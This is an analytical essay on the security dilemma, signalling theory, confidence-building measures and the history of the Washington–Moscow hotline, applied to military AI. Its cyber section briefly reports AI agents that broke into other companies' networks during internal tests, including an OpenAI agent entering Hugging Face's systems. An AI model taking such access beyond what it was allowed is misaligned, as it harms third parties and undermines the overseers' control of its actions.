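# Hotlines, warnings and signals of intent between rival states with military AI: do they prevent miscalculation?

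## How rival states misread each other, and what AI changes

Rival states sometimes come close to a war neither wants because each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Since the 1960s, governments have tried to reduce this danger by installing hotlines, announcing missile launches and exercises in advance, and agreeing on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan strikes, steer vehicles and run cyber operations. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, meaning unintended or unexplained behaviour by an AI system that a rival could take for a deliberate act.

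### The security dilemma and the spiral

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard statement of it, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a state that builds a navy to protect its merchant ships can also use it to raid another state's coast. Jervis's example is Britain and Germany before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the Germans also knew that the Royal Navy could seize their colonies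 and trade in any quarrel.

The same thing can happen in days rather than years. Suppose state A hears a rumour of trouble and scatters its bombers to remote airfields, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. State B's satellites photograph the bombers leaving. B's analysts know that scattering protects the bombers, but they also know that A would scatter them the day before an attack, so B puts its missile crews on higher alert. A's analysts, who began with a rumour, now have a real change in B's forces to report. A's leaders conclude that they were right to worry and raise their own alert again.

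A spiral is a series of moves like this, in which each side's defensive step looks hostile to the other and provokes the next. Neither government in the example has lied, and both want only to be safe. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits Jervis with showing that the process has a rational basis, so that states with compatible goals can still end up at war.

Rival states may keep arming even when each would prefer mutual restraint, because none can be sure the others will stop. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each prefers stag to rabbit, but if one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes. Any hunter who doubts the others therefore has a reason to chase a rabbit first. In the military version, each state's best outcome is mutual restraint and its worst is being the only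 one disarmed. Talking does not automatically help, because a hunter who voices doubts gives the others a reason to expect him to run, which makes them more likely to run themselves.

Jervis also explains that the dilemma is more severe for some states than others, depending largely on what a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. States that a surprise attack cannot destroy "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". Anything that shortens the time a state can wait before acting makes the dilemma worse, and AI may shorten it.

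### Miscalculation, inadvertent escalation and accidental escalation

The example of the two alerts could end badly in several ways, and the remedies differ. Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, define escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds are therefore subjective, and a state can cross one without knowing it exists.

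In deliberate escalation, a government widens a war to win it or to warn an enemy, and the usual answer is deterrence. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the government did not foresee how it would affect the rival. A's scattering of its bombers is an example. To prevent this kind of escalation, RAND recommends that each side make its thresholds clear, and cites the warning to Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons in the first Gulf War. Accidental escalation starts with something no authority ordered, such as a malfunction or a pilot straying across a border. States can address it mostly through their own training, discipline and rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire).

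A government miscalculates when it decides to escalate because of a false belief about its rival's intentions, capabilities or actions. One side's accident can easily lead the other to miscalculate. For example, a navigation fault might carry one of state A's bombers over the border, and state B might bomb A's airfields in the belief that A sent the bomber deliberately.

Professionals make these mistakes too. The RAND study followed a 2004 US Air Force war game in which uncontrolled escalation surprised both the players and the people running it. The study also found that Chinese and American military doctrine both prized surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that neither seemed to account for how an adversary might react to them in a limited war.

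### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step that makes a state's military activity easier for a rival to read or discuss without limiting the state's forces. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that such measures are voluntary and non-binding, and distinguishes them from arms control. An arms control treaty may cap the number of missiles and provide for inspectors to count them, whereas a state that promises to announce its missile tests keeps all its missiles and usually can't be punished for failing to announce a test.

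Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, point out that rivals need little trust to begin using measures such as hotlines, but that either can withdraw in protest at something the other has done. Emma Ashford, in the Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021), writes that no such measure can stop a state determined to overturn the existing order. At most, it can help a security-seeker, a state that prefers mutual restraint to gaining by attack, to avoid a war it does not want.

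The edges of the category are blurred. Shoker and her co-authors include measures by which states restrict their own behaviour or capabilities, and other writers include steps that one state takes alone. The main families are these:

- A hotline is a standing direct channel between two governments or militaries for use in a crisis, and Washington and Moscow set up the first after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.
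- With a launch notice, a state warns a rival of a missile test or space launch that the rival's radar crews might take for an attack.
- Under an arrangement for shared early warning, each side can compare what its own satellites and radars show with the other side's data.
- States announce military exercises, invite observers to them or hold them jointly, so that troops massing for practice do not look like an invasion force.
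- Rules for encounters, such as the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, set out how crews should behave when rival ships or aircraft meet.
- In a declared limit on AI, a government says which decisions it will not leave to software.
- Through a channel for AI incidents, one government could ask another about a system's strange behaviour, or explain its own.

### Where militaries use AI

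Competition in AI can be a security dilemma. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai said in May 2026, in remarks carried by the newsletter aisafetychina, that the harder China and the United States each seek security through a technological lead, the more insecurity both may create. Four uses of AI matter most to how rival states misread each other.

The first is warning and intelligence analysis. In the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to write an intelligence report. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), the report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. The finding was false. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", and *Experts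 warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) repeats the remark. Both accounts relay CNN's reporting, so they amount to one piece of evidence, and the source's judgement of how near war came is hard to check. People stayed in control throughout, but they came close to using force against a nuclear-armed rival because of false information from software, which is miscalculation in the plain sense.

AI is also moving closer to nuclear decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes that testimony and Cotton's assurance that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

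Planning aids are a second use. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) describes American use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in operations in Venezuela and Iran. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, cited AI-directed strikes in the Iran war as evidence that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. American planning software has thus become part of how China sees the threat.

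Uncrewed vehicles, the third use, bring AI into places where rival forces meet. The Washington think tank CNAS noted in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that drones had already figured in escalatory incidents in the South China Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. Badman and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that weapons which use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions may perform poorly in unfamiliar surroundings and escalate in ways nobody anticipated. Shoker and her co-authors, however, noted in 2024 that the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not seem to provoke more retaliation than remotely piloted drones did. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so their behavior is weak evidence of how two states in a tense peace would react.

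In cyber operations, the fourth use, the clearest recent examples come from companies rather than armies. Biddle recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their systems had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. In one case, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, reportedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, treats that incident as a reason for Washington and Beijing to keep talking. Nobody mistook these intrusions for acts of war, but an identical intrusion into a military network during a crisis would be much harder to explain.

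### Three changes that matter for misreading

AI may leave people too little time to confer. American writers have used the word "hyperwar", and Chinese writers the phrase battlefield "singularity", for fighting that moves faster than people can follow. CNAS describes how this could happen even if neither side wants it. Each may hand decisions to machines because it fears that the other will, and a minor mishap could then grow into a catastrophe before anyone intervenes. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gives an example in proposals that AsiaOne reports. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network, and the other country reads the response as an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. This is the same spiral as in the two alerts, but it moves too fast for officials to telephone each other. Speed also weakens the protection that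 Jervis saw in being hard to destroy, because a state that could safely wait may have delegated its first moves to software that acts immediately.

Outsiders also cannot see the limits of a rival's software. Before 1914, British observers could at least count German battleships. In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, describes a "double-distinguishability problem": the same AI software may sit in civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. States have a reason to refuse inspection of their software, since it might expose weaknesses to a rival. Even specialists disagree about what is in service. In March 2026 two analysts told Euronews that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military. But the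 Irregular Warfare Center cites a February 2026 study by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, that documents Chinese AI in warship management, threat evaluation and uncrewed systems. CNAS allows that AI could also make rivals easier to understand by improving the analysis of intelligence. That may prove true of ships and missiles, but it is less plausible for the software inside a drone.

The third change is that blame becomes harder to assign, because the victim of damage by an AI system may be unable to tell a malfunction from an order. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, divides an AI-driven military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis may begin with a technical failure, such as an error that engineers can identify, one that they cannot, or a distorted signal from the natural world. It may also begin with a government's decision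 to use the system, or with a use that no government authorised. The injured state sees the action and its effect, but must choose a response without seeing how the crisis began. Responding with its own AI systems creates further chances for error.

Even the government that owns an autonomous system might not know whether something the system did was an accident. CNAS points out that such a system may follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would never have wanted. A human officer understands an instruction to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but CNAS wrote in 2021 that no AI system could understand guidance so broad. Language models are now far more capable than the systems CNAS was describing, but commanders still cannot foresee every situation in which a machine will apply their orders.

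Jiang proposes a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Shoker and her co-authors suggest that a state would be more credible in blaming a flaw if it had disclosed that flaw beforehand. But a government that had ordered an attack would also have good reason to call it a malfunction, and its rival would know this. Exchanging signals can therefore lower the chance of a spiral only if someone uses the channel in time and the state at the other end has a reason to believe the message.

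## When a message can change a rival's mind: the theory

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

A reassuring message can calm one rival and embolden another. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes two ways a government's mistake about its rival can lead to war. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the book, *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, summarize them.

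In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival because it expects pressure to improve the rival's behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or offended and hardens its position. The first government decides it was too mild and adds pressure, and two states with only minor quarrels can end up at war. Conciliation is safer in such a case. In the deterrence model, firmness is safer and the mistake is to make concessions. The rival believes its threats won the concessions, so it threatens again and asks for more. When the conceding government finally stands firm, the rival thinks the warning is a bluff, goes too far and starts a war.

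Suppose state A pulls its bombers back from the border and telephones state B to say that it wants no war. If B had raised its alert out of fear, the call gives B a reason to stand down. If B was planning an attack and wondering whether A would resist, B learns that A is nervous and that A's bombers are now further away.

Jervis (1988) notes in *War and Misperception* that both overestimating and underestimating a rival's hostility have led to war. The British and French politicians who appeased Hitler completely misread him, while their critics failed to see that only war would stop him. Before 1914, British officials argued over what Germany wanted, and Jervis wrote that historians still could not be sure whether British policy rested on the right answer.

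Some states fit neither model. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, points out that the deterrence model assumes a highly expansionist adversary that feels secure and knows the defender has no aggressive aims against it. But a state can be both greedy and insecure, in which case threats add to its fears and concessions may feed its ambitions. The MIT notes also describe aggressors that do not know they are aggressors. The notes' example is Germany under Wilhelm II, which forgot each aggressive act as soon as it had committed it. Leaders of such a state may see firmness as unprovoked malice, so appeasement may be safer even though the state is an aggressor.

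### How sure a state has to be

A simple game shows how confident a state must be to choose restraint. Two states choose at the same time whether to show restraint or attack. Each is either a security-seeker or an aggressor, and neither knows which the other is. The numbers below show how much a state values each outcome.

| | Rival restrains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security-seeker restrains | 4 | 0 |
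| Security-seeker attacks | 3 | 1 |
| Aggressor restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Aggressor attacks | 5 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. A security-seeker that restrains expects 4p, because it gets 4 if the rival also restrains and nothing if the rival attacks. If it attacks, it expects 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is better only when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, which means p must be above 1/2. A security-seeker will therefore attack a rival that it thinks more likely than not to attack, even though it likes mutual restraint best. An aggressor expects 4p from restraint and 1 + 4p from attack, so it attacks whatever it believes about the rival.

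Suppose a state believes there is a 0.4 chance that its rival is a security-seeker, and that every security-seeking rival restrains. Then p is 0.4, restraint is worth 1.6, attack is worth 1.8, and the state attacks. A message could change this decision, depending on which kinds of rival would send it. Imagine 100 possible rivals, 40 security-seekers and 60 aggressors, and that 90% of the security-seekers send a reassuring signal. If 90% of the aggressors also send it, the signal comes from 36 security-seekers and 54 aggressors. The chance that a sender is a security-seeker is then 36 in 90, or 0.4, the same as before.

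If only 30% of the aggressors send the signal, it comes from 36 security-seekers and 18 aggressors. The chance that a sender is a security-seeker rises to 36 in 54, or about 0.67. Restraint is now worth about 2.67 and attack about 2.33, so the state holds back. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(seeker, given the signal) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67

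With these starting beliefs, the signal changes the state's decision whenever fewer than 60% of aggressors would send it. The signal need not prove good intentions, and a state that trusts it still runs a one-in-three risk of facing an aggressor. A more suspicious state needs a better signal. If the state had started at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the same signal would have raised its belief only to 0.43, and the state would still have attacked.

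Four of the forty security-seekers and 42 of the sixty aggressors send nothing, so a state that hears nothing should lower its estimate of the probability that its rival is a security-seeker from 0.4 to about 0.09. Once a reassuring signal has become customary, a security-seeker that fails to send it, perhaps because nobody was on duty, looks much more dangerous than it is.

The reasoning so far depends on a security-seeking rival holding back, but that rival faces the same choice and has its own doubts. If a state's belief that its rival is a security-seeker is 0.67, p reaches 1/2 only if at least three quarters of security-seekers hold back. Each state therefore has to judge both the other's character and what the other thinks of it, so a signal that reassures only one side may not prevent an attack.

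### Signals that cost something

An aggressor will not send a signal that is too costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can send to other states. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens would punish them for breaking. They bear the sunk cost whatever happens next, but are punished only if they break the commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

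Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that a government must pay for mobilisation whatever the outcome, but mobilisation also improves its chances in a war and so makes fighting more attractive. When he includes both effects in one model, bluffing becomes possible again. A rival that sees troops mobilise therefore can't safely conclude that their government is determined to fight.

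Mobilisation is in any case a poor way to reassure a frightened rival. A state can prove its determination by spending heavily, because a state that cared less about the dispute would not spend as much. Reassurance is harder, as the game above shows. Suppose that both sides will attack unless A's signal persuades B to restrain itself. Persuading B would raise a security-seeking A's payoff from 1 to 4, a gain of 3, and an aggressive A's payoff from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. If the signal cost 3.5, only an aggressive A would send it. An expensive signal can therefore reassure B only if it costs an aggressor more than it costs a security-seeker.

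Some acts meet this condition. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, list cutting military investment, passing up easy chances to expand and buying mainly defensive technology. An army that never meant to cross a river loses little by giving up its bridging equipment. According to Yoder and Haynes, the pessimistic school known as offensive realism objects that restraint also exposes a well-meaning state to attack. A convincing concession may be too dangerous to make, because an aggressor could easily copy a smaller, safer one.

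In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Trustworthy states can begin with a small concession that carries some risk and make larger ones only if the other side responds in kind. Kydd applies this argument to Mikhail Gorbachev's conduct at the end of the Cold War.

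Yoder and Haynes model this argument as a game played twice, with different stakes in each round. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative rival, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the rival exploits it. A hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits a cooperative rival, and its other payoffs are the same. Let t be the initial chance that the rival is benign, and let w be the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second-round stakes.

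- By cooperating in the first round, a hostile state gives up 1 × w, whatever its rival does. In return it may deceive a benign rival into cooperating in the second round, which is worth 2 with probability t. The deception does not pay if w is greater than 2t.
- A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains w if its rival is benign and loses w if its rival is hostile. When t is below 1/2, this is an expected loss of w(1 − 2t). It accepts the loss for the sake of second-round cooperation, which is also worth 2t, as long as w is less than 2t / (1 − 2t).

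Between these two limits, benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, so each side learns which type the other is. If t is 1/3, the first-round stakes must be between two thirds and twice those of the second. The upper limit is always above the lower one, so Kydd concludes that security-seekers can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. But the gap narrows quickly as t falls. If t is 0.1, the first-round stakes must be between 0.20 and 0.25 of those in the second, and a government that does not know t exactly could easily choose stakes outside that range.

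Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate, as Kydd's model predicts. But low initial trust reduced cooperation far more than the model predicts. Pairs of benign players who began with little trust failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes.

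### Why cheap talk can still work

Most of what passes over a hotline is cheap talk, messages a state can send at no loss to itself, whether they are true or false. The case against cheap talk follows from the game above, in which every state, of either kind, wants its rival to show restraint. Even a security-seeker that has decided to attack gets 3 if its rival shows restraint and 1 if it doesn't. So every state has a reason to promise restraint, and the promise carries no information, just as the signal carried none when 90% of both kinds sent it.

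The argument fails if words can have harmful consequences. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a threatened state that can seek new allies, arm itself or strike first, as well as give way or stand firm. He finds that an adversary's cheap talk can then affect how the state perceives the adversary's intentions. A demand is easy to make, but it may drive the listener into a hostile alliance, so a government that cares little about the issue has reason to keep quiet.

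Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found a different reason why talk can work. In their model, two states decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds bears a cost c, and gains a small advantage μ if its rival has not built. A state that does not build loses d if its rival does, and d is larger than any state's cost of building. Each state knows its own c but not its rival's, and the two costs are independent. The cost can include a leader's moral reluctance as well as the other uses he has for the funds. States whose cost is below μ build whatever their rival does, and Baliga and Sjöström assume that these aggressors are very rare.

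Without talk, even a few aggressive states can be enough to cause an arms race. Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that d is 12 and that μ is 0.1. Only 1% of states are then certain to build. But a state that sees a 1% risk of losing 12 will build if its own cost is below about 0.22, so 2.2% of states now build. Against a 2.2% risk, 3.6% build, then 5.3%, and so on until every state builds. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition requires that the share of states with a cost of c or less, multiplied by d, is never smaller than c. When it holds, an arms race is certain, even though the states are rational, understand the rules and know that both sides are very probably peaceful.

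Baliga and Sjöström then let each state send one free message, Dove or Hawk, before it decides. They show that the states can respond in a way that makes the messages informative. States with a very low cost of building ("very tough") say Dove and build anyway. Those with a slightly higher cost ("fairly tough") say Hawk. The rest, the "normal" states, say Dove and mean it. The table shows the outcomes.

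| | Very tough rival (Dove) | Fairly tough rival (Hawk) | Normal rival (Dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough state (Dove) | both build | both build | only the very tough state builds |
| Fairly tough state (Hawk) | both build | neither builds | both build |
| Normal state (Dove) | only the very tough state builds | both build | neither builds |

A fairly tough state says Hawk, even though this provokes every rival that says Dove, because it cares most about matching its rival's choice. Saying Hawk lets it predict the rival, which will build if it said Dove and hold back if it also said Hawk. If the fairly tough state said Dove, it would have to gamble that its rival was sincere, which it dislikes doing because building costs it little. Very tough states say Dove because that gives them the best chance of an unarmed victim. Normal states say Dove because saying Hawk would involve them in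 more arms races.

The messages stop the decision to build from spreading from aggressors to states that are almost aggressors, then to slightly more peaceful ones, until everyone builds. Once the fairly tough states have identified themselves by saying Hawk, a normal state that hears Dove knows that its rival is either normal or one of the few very tough states. The remaining risk is too small to justify building. Talking alone therefore reduces the probability of an arms race from one to a level that approaches zero as aggressors become rarer.

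The drawback is that normal states sometimes trust a liar. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no arrangement of free messages can avoid this without making an arms race certain again, because an aggressor will never reveal itself. They compare two episodes between Britain and Germany. In 1912, Churchill sincerely proposed a pause in battleship building, and the Germans took a hawkish line. In 1935, Hitler signed an accord that limited his fleet to 35% of Britain's, but he did not intend to keep it. Their example of a hawk that made peace is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Baliga and Sjöström assign each leader's type with hindsight.

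Even in the model, messages do not always prevent an arms race. Both sides might ignore them, in which case the arms race is again certain. In another possible outcome, the messages carry some information, but peace results only about half the time. The model does not predict which outcome two governments will reach. Free messages can also help only if aggressors are rare, so they could not have helped in the earlier game, where a state thought its rival had a 60% chance of being an aggressor.

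### When both sides doubt the situation itself

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states are uncertain about each other's preferences. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study states that are uncertain about the balance between attack and defence, which is the same for both. If military technology favours attack, both states want to attack whatever the other does, but if it favours defence, both prefer mutual restraint. Each state gets its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the balance. Acharya and Ramsay have the First World War in mind, when governments disagreed about whether the attacker had the advantage.

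They find that neither state ever restrains itself, however strongly the balance really favours defence and however small the errors in the states' estimates. Suppose that some states do restrain themselves when their estimates are favourable enough, and consider the one with the least favourable estimate. In the simplest version of the model, its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher. A rival with a lower estimate attacks, so the state can expect restraint with a probability of at most one half. If it needs a higher probability than that to restrain itself, it attacks, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning applies whatever the least favourable estimate is.

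The result depends on how much confidence a state needs. The worked game is borderline because the state needs exactly 1/2. If attacking a restrained rival were worth 3.5 to a security-seeker instead of 3, the security-seeker would need 2/3 and would be caught in the trap.

This is strange because both states may be certain that defence has the advantage, and each may be certain that the other is certain. But A might still wonder whether B is sure that A is sure that B is sure, and the chain always reaches a point where one state is no longer certain. Acharya and Ramsay treat such chains as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them, and do not suppose that leaders work through them.

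Talk does little to help in this setting. If only one state can speak, no finite set of messages gets either side to hold back. If each can send one of two messages, both still attack when a security-seeker gains only a little by matching a rival's restraint instead of exploiting it. With the worked game's other values unchanged, this happens when attacking a restrained rival is worth more than about 3.86 to the security-seeker, compared with 4 for peace. This contrasts with Baliga and Sjöström's result because their states vary in how much they care about matching the rival's choice, so different states choose different messages. When the doubt is about a shared fact, that variation disappears, and each state sends whatever message is most likely to make its rival hold back.

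Acharya and Ramsay could not prove that every form of talk fails, and they show that states can cooperate if their incentives favour restraint strongly enough. They also suspect that costly signals would often succeed where talk does not. Yoder and Haynes likewise point out that a result about costless messages does not refute Kydd's argument about risky concessions.

For military AI, the two kinds of doubt are hard to separate. A government may wonder both what its rival wants and whether autonomous weapons give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. Talking about intentions addresses only the first doubt. Baliga and Sjöström accept that their result does not apply when the advantage of striking first is large, because even a state that expects its rival to hold back may then prefer to strike.

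### Assumptions that real rivals break

In all these models, a state is a single person with fixed preferences. Baliga and Sjöström call this the main gap in their model, since extremists on both sides may want talks to fail and can stage riots to frighten the other country's leader. The president on the hotline may be sincere while a general or a coalition partner has other plans, and the listener has to guess whose intentions will prevail.

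The models also assume that each state knows its own motives and the motives its rival might have. Glaser's greedy but insecure states don't fit this assumption, and neither do the aggressors in the MIT notes that believe they are innocent. The leader of such an aggressor might call a rival and sincerely promise peace. He would pass any test of honesty, but the rival would still be in danger.

In the models, messages arrive, both sides understand them in the same way, and nobody attacks by accident. Baliga and Sjöström write that cheap talk cannot be the solution if the underlying problem is a faulty warning system. Their point matters for software that might report an attack that is not happening. Two governments could be entirely convinced of each other's good will and still face a false alarm, and a way of checking the data would then help more than another assurance about motives.

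Leaders are also poor at the calculation that Bayes' rule requires. According to the MIT notes, policymakers tend to think that circumstances forced them to act aggressively, and they assume the other side knows this. They therefore mistake hostility they provoked for unprovoked malice. In the worked game, such a leader would underestimate how often a frightened security-seeker puts its missiles on alert. If frightened security-seekers do so as often as aggressors, the alert doesn't help tell them apart, but the leader will still treat it as strong evidence of aggression.

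Finally, the worked game assumed that 30% of aggressors would send a reassuring signal, but nobody knows the real figure. A government has met its rival only once, in one set of circumstances, so it can't count how often states of each kind send such a signal. Jervis adds that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the relevant records open.

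## Hotlines: how they work and when they go unanswered

The models of signalling assume that a message arrives and that the recipient can answer. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet leaders could not rely on either.

### Letters in the Cuban missile crisis

In a letter to President Kennedy on 26 October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered a way to end the Cuban missile crisis. He suggested that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay there (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time, and the White House received it at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours later. The embassy staff had to translate the letter, encode it and send it as a telegram. According to *Embassy Moscow* (Mullins, 2013), they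 handled about a dozen major messages this way within a week.

Khrushchev changed his mind while his offer was on its way. The historian Serhii Plokhy explains in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday* that Khrushchev woke on 27 October, saw that the Americans had not invaded, and decided to demand more. His new message, which also asked for American missiles to leave Turkey, came only hours after Kennedy's advisers had read the first. The advisers spent part of that day trying to work out which of his contradictory statements was the latest.

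Public radio was faster. On 28 October, Khrushchev broadcast his agreement, and Kennedy answered before he had the official text (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). In the same reply, Kennedy explained that an American aircraft had strayed over Soviet territory because its pilot made a navigational error. Khrushchev had complained about the flight in his own message, so he had to decide what the flight meant before he heard the American explanation.

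A faster link would not have solved everything. Mullins notes that Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged Kennedy early in the crisis to write privately to Khrushchev before using force. Kennedy's advisers dropped the idea because they thought Khrushchev could exploit any letter they could come up with. The settlement also depended on a secret promise about the missiles in Turkey, which the president's brother Robert made in person to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

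### The link of 1963

The idea of a direct line between Washington and Moscow predates the Cuban missile crisis. Simon and Simon (2017) report in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that Thomas Schelling, a theorist of conflict, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested one to American officials in 1958. Washington formally proposed it in April 1962, but negotiations stalled until after the crisis. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, which Kennedy (1963) called a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

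The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, requires each government to keep the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its own leader, but it does not require the leader to reply.

According to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the hotline linked teleprinters, machines that print typed messages, by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. A written message gives the reader time to think, and Simon and Simon explain that the designers rejected a telephone because leaders might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or decide too quickly, and interpreters might make mistakes.

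### Following a message from one leader to the other

The best record of how the line worked comes from the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian describes Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's message of 5 June as the first substantive one since the line opened. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days.

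Someone must first decide to use the line. Tension had been growing since mid-May, when Egypt ordered United Nations troops out of Sinai and then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israel, but neither leader used the hotline until the fighting began. Simon and Simon think Moscow should have used it earlier.

Drafting can be slow when several people must agree. Simon and Simon believe that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, drafted most of Kosygin's messages. It agreed on one message on the night of 5 June, which went out about ten hours later. Small mistakes can also give offence. When American operators asked how to address the premier, their Soviet colleagues told them "Comrade Kosygin", and Johnson's first message began that way. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, then US ambassador in Moscow, recalls that the Soviets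 wondered whether Johnson was mocking them.

Operators then encode the message and send it. Each side supplies the tapes the other needs to decode its messages. A readable message therefore almost certainly comes from the right terminal, but this does not prove who wrote or approved it. The Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would be at the American end, and would not begin until he was there.

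Each leader writes in his own language, so the receiving side does the translating. In Washington, a translator first gave the meaning of the Russian text at sight, then produced a rough translation and finally an official one. According to the documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a message on 8 June took 27 minutes to arrive, and Johnson had already replied by the time the official translation was ready, more than two hours after the first translation.

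Finally, the reader must decide what to say and have the authority to say it. The notes in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* make it possible to time each stage. The table shows three exchanges in Washington time.

| | 6 June, evening | 10 June, first exchange | 10 June, last exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow sends | 6:07 | 8:48 | 11:31 |
| Washington receives | 6:10 | 8:52 | 11:34 |
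| First translation | 6:12 | 9:00 | 11:40 |
| Johnson receives it | 6:15 | 9:05 | 11:43 |
| Johnson approves a reply | 7:45 | 9:30 | 11:54 |
| Washington sends the reply | 8:23 | 9:39 | 11:58 |
| Total | 2 h 16 min | 51 min | 27 min |

Transmission took three or four minutes in these cases. Deciding what to say was the longest stage each time, taking Johnson and his advisers 90 minutes on 6 June and 11 minutes in the last exchange. Faster equipment could have saved little of that time. Even 27 minutes would be far too long if two automated cyber defences were attacking each other's networks, as in Tianjiao Jiang's example.

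### What the messages of 1967 changed

The best-documented effect concerned a false accusation in the Soviet press that American aircraft had joined Israel's attacks. American diplomats had complained to little effect, but on 6 June Johnson complained to Kosygin over the hotline, telling him, "you know where our carriers are". Simon and Simon report that Moscow then asked its naval forces in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part. They reported that none had, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press.

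Johnson could have made the same denial even if it were false, but Moscow could check it with its own ships. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, however, and American officials went on trying to disprove a story that Moscow had already dropped.

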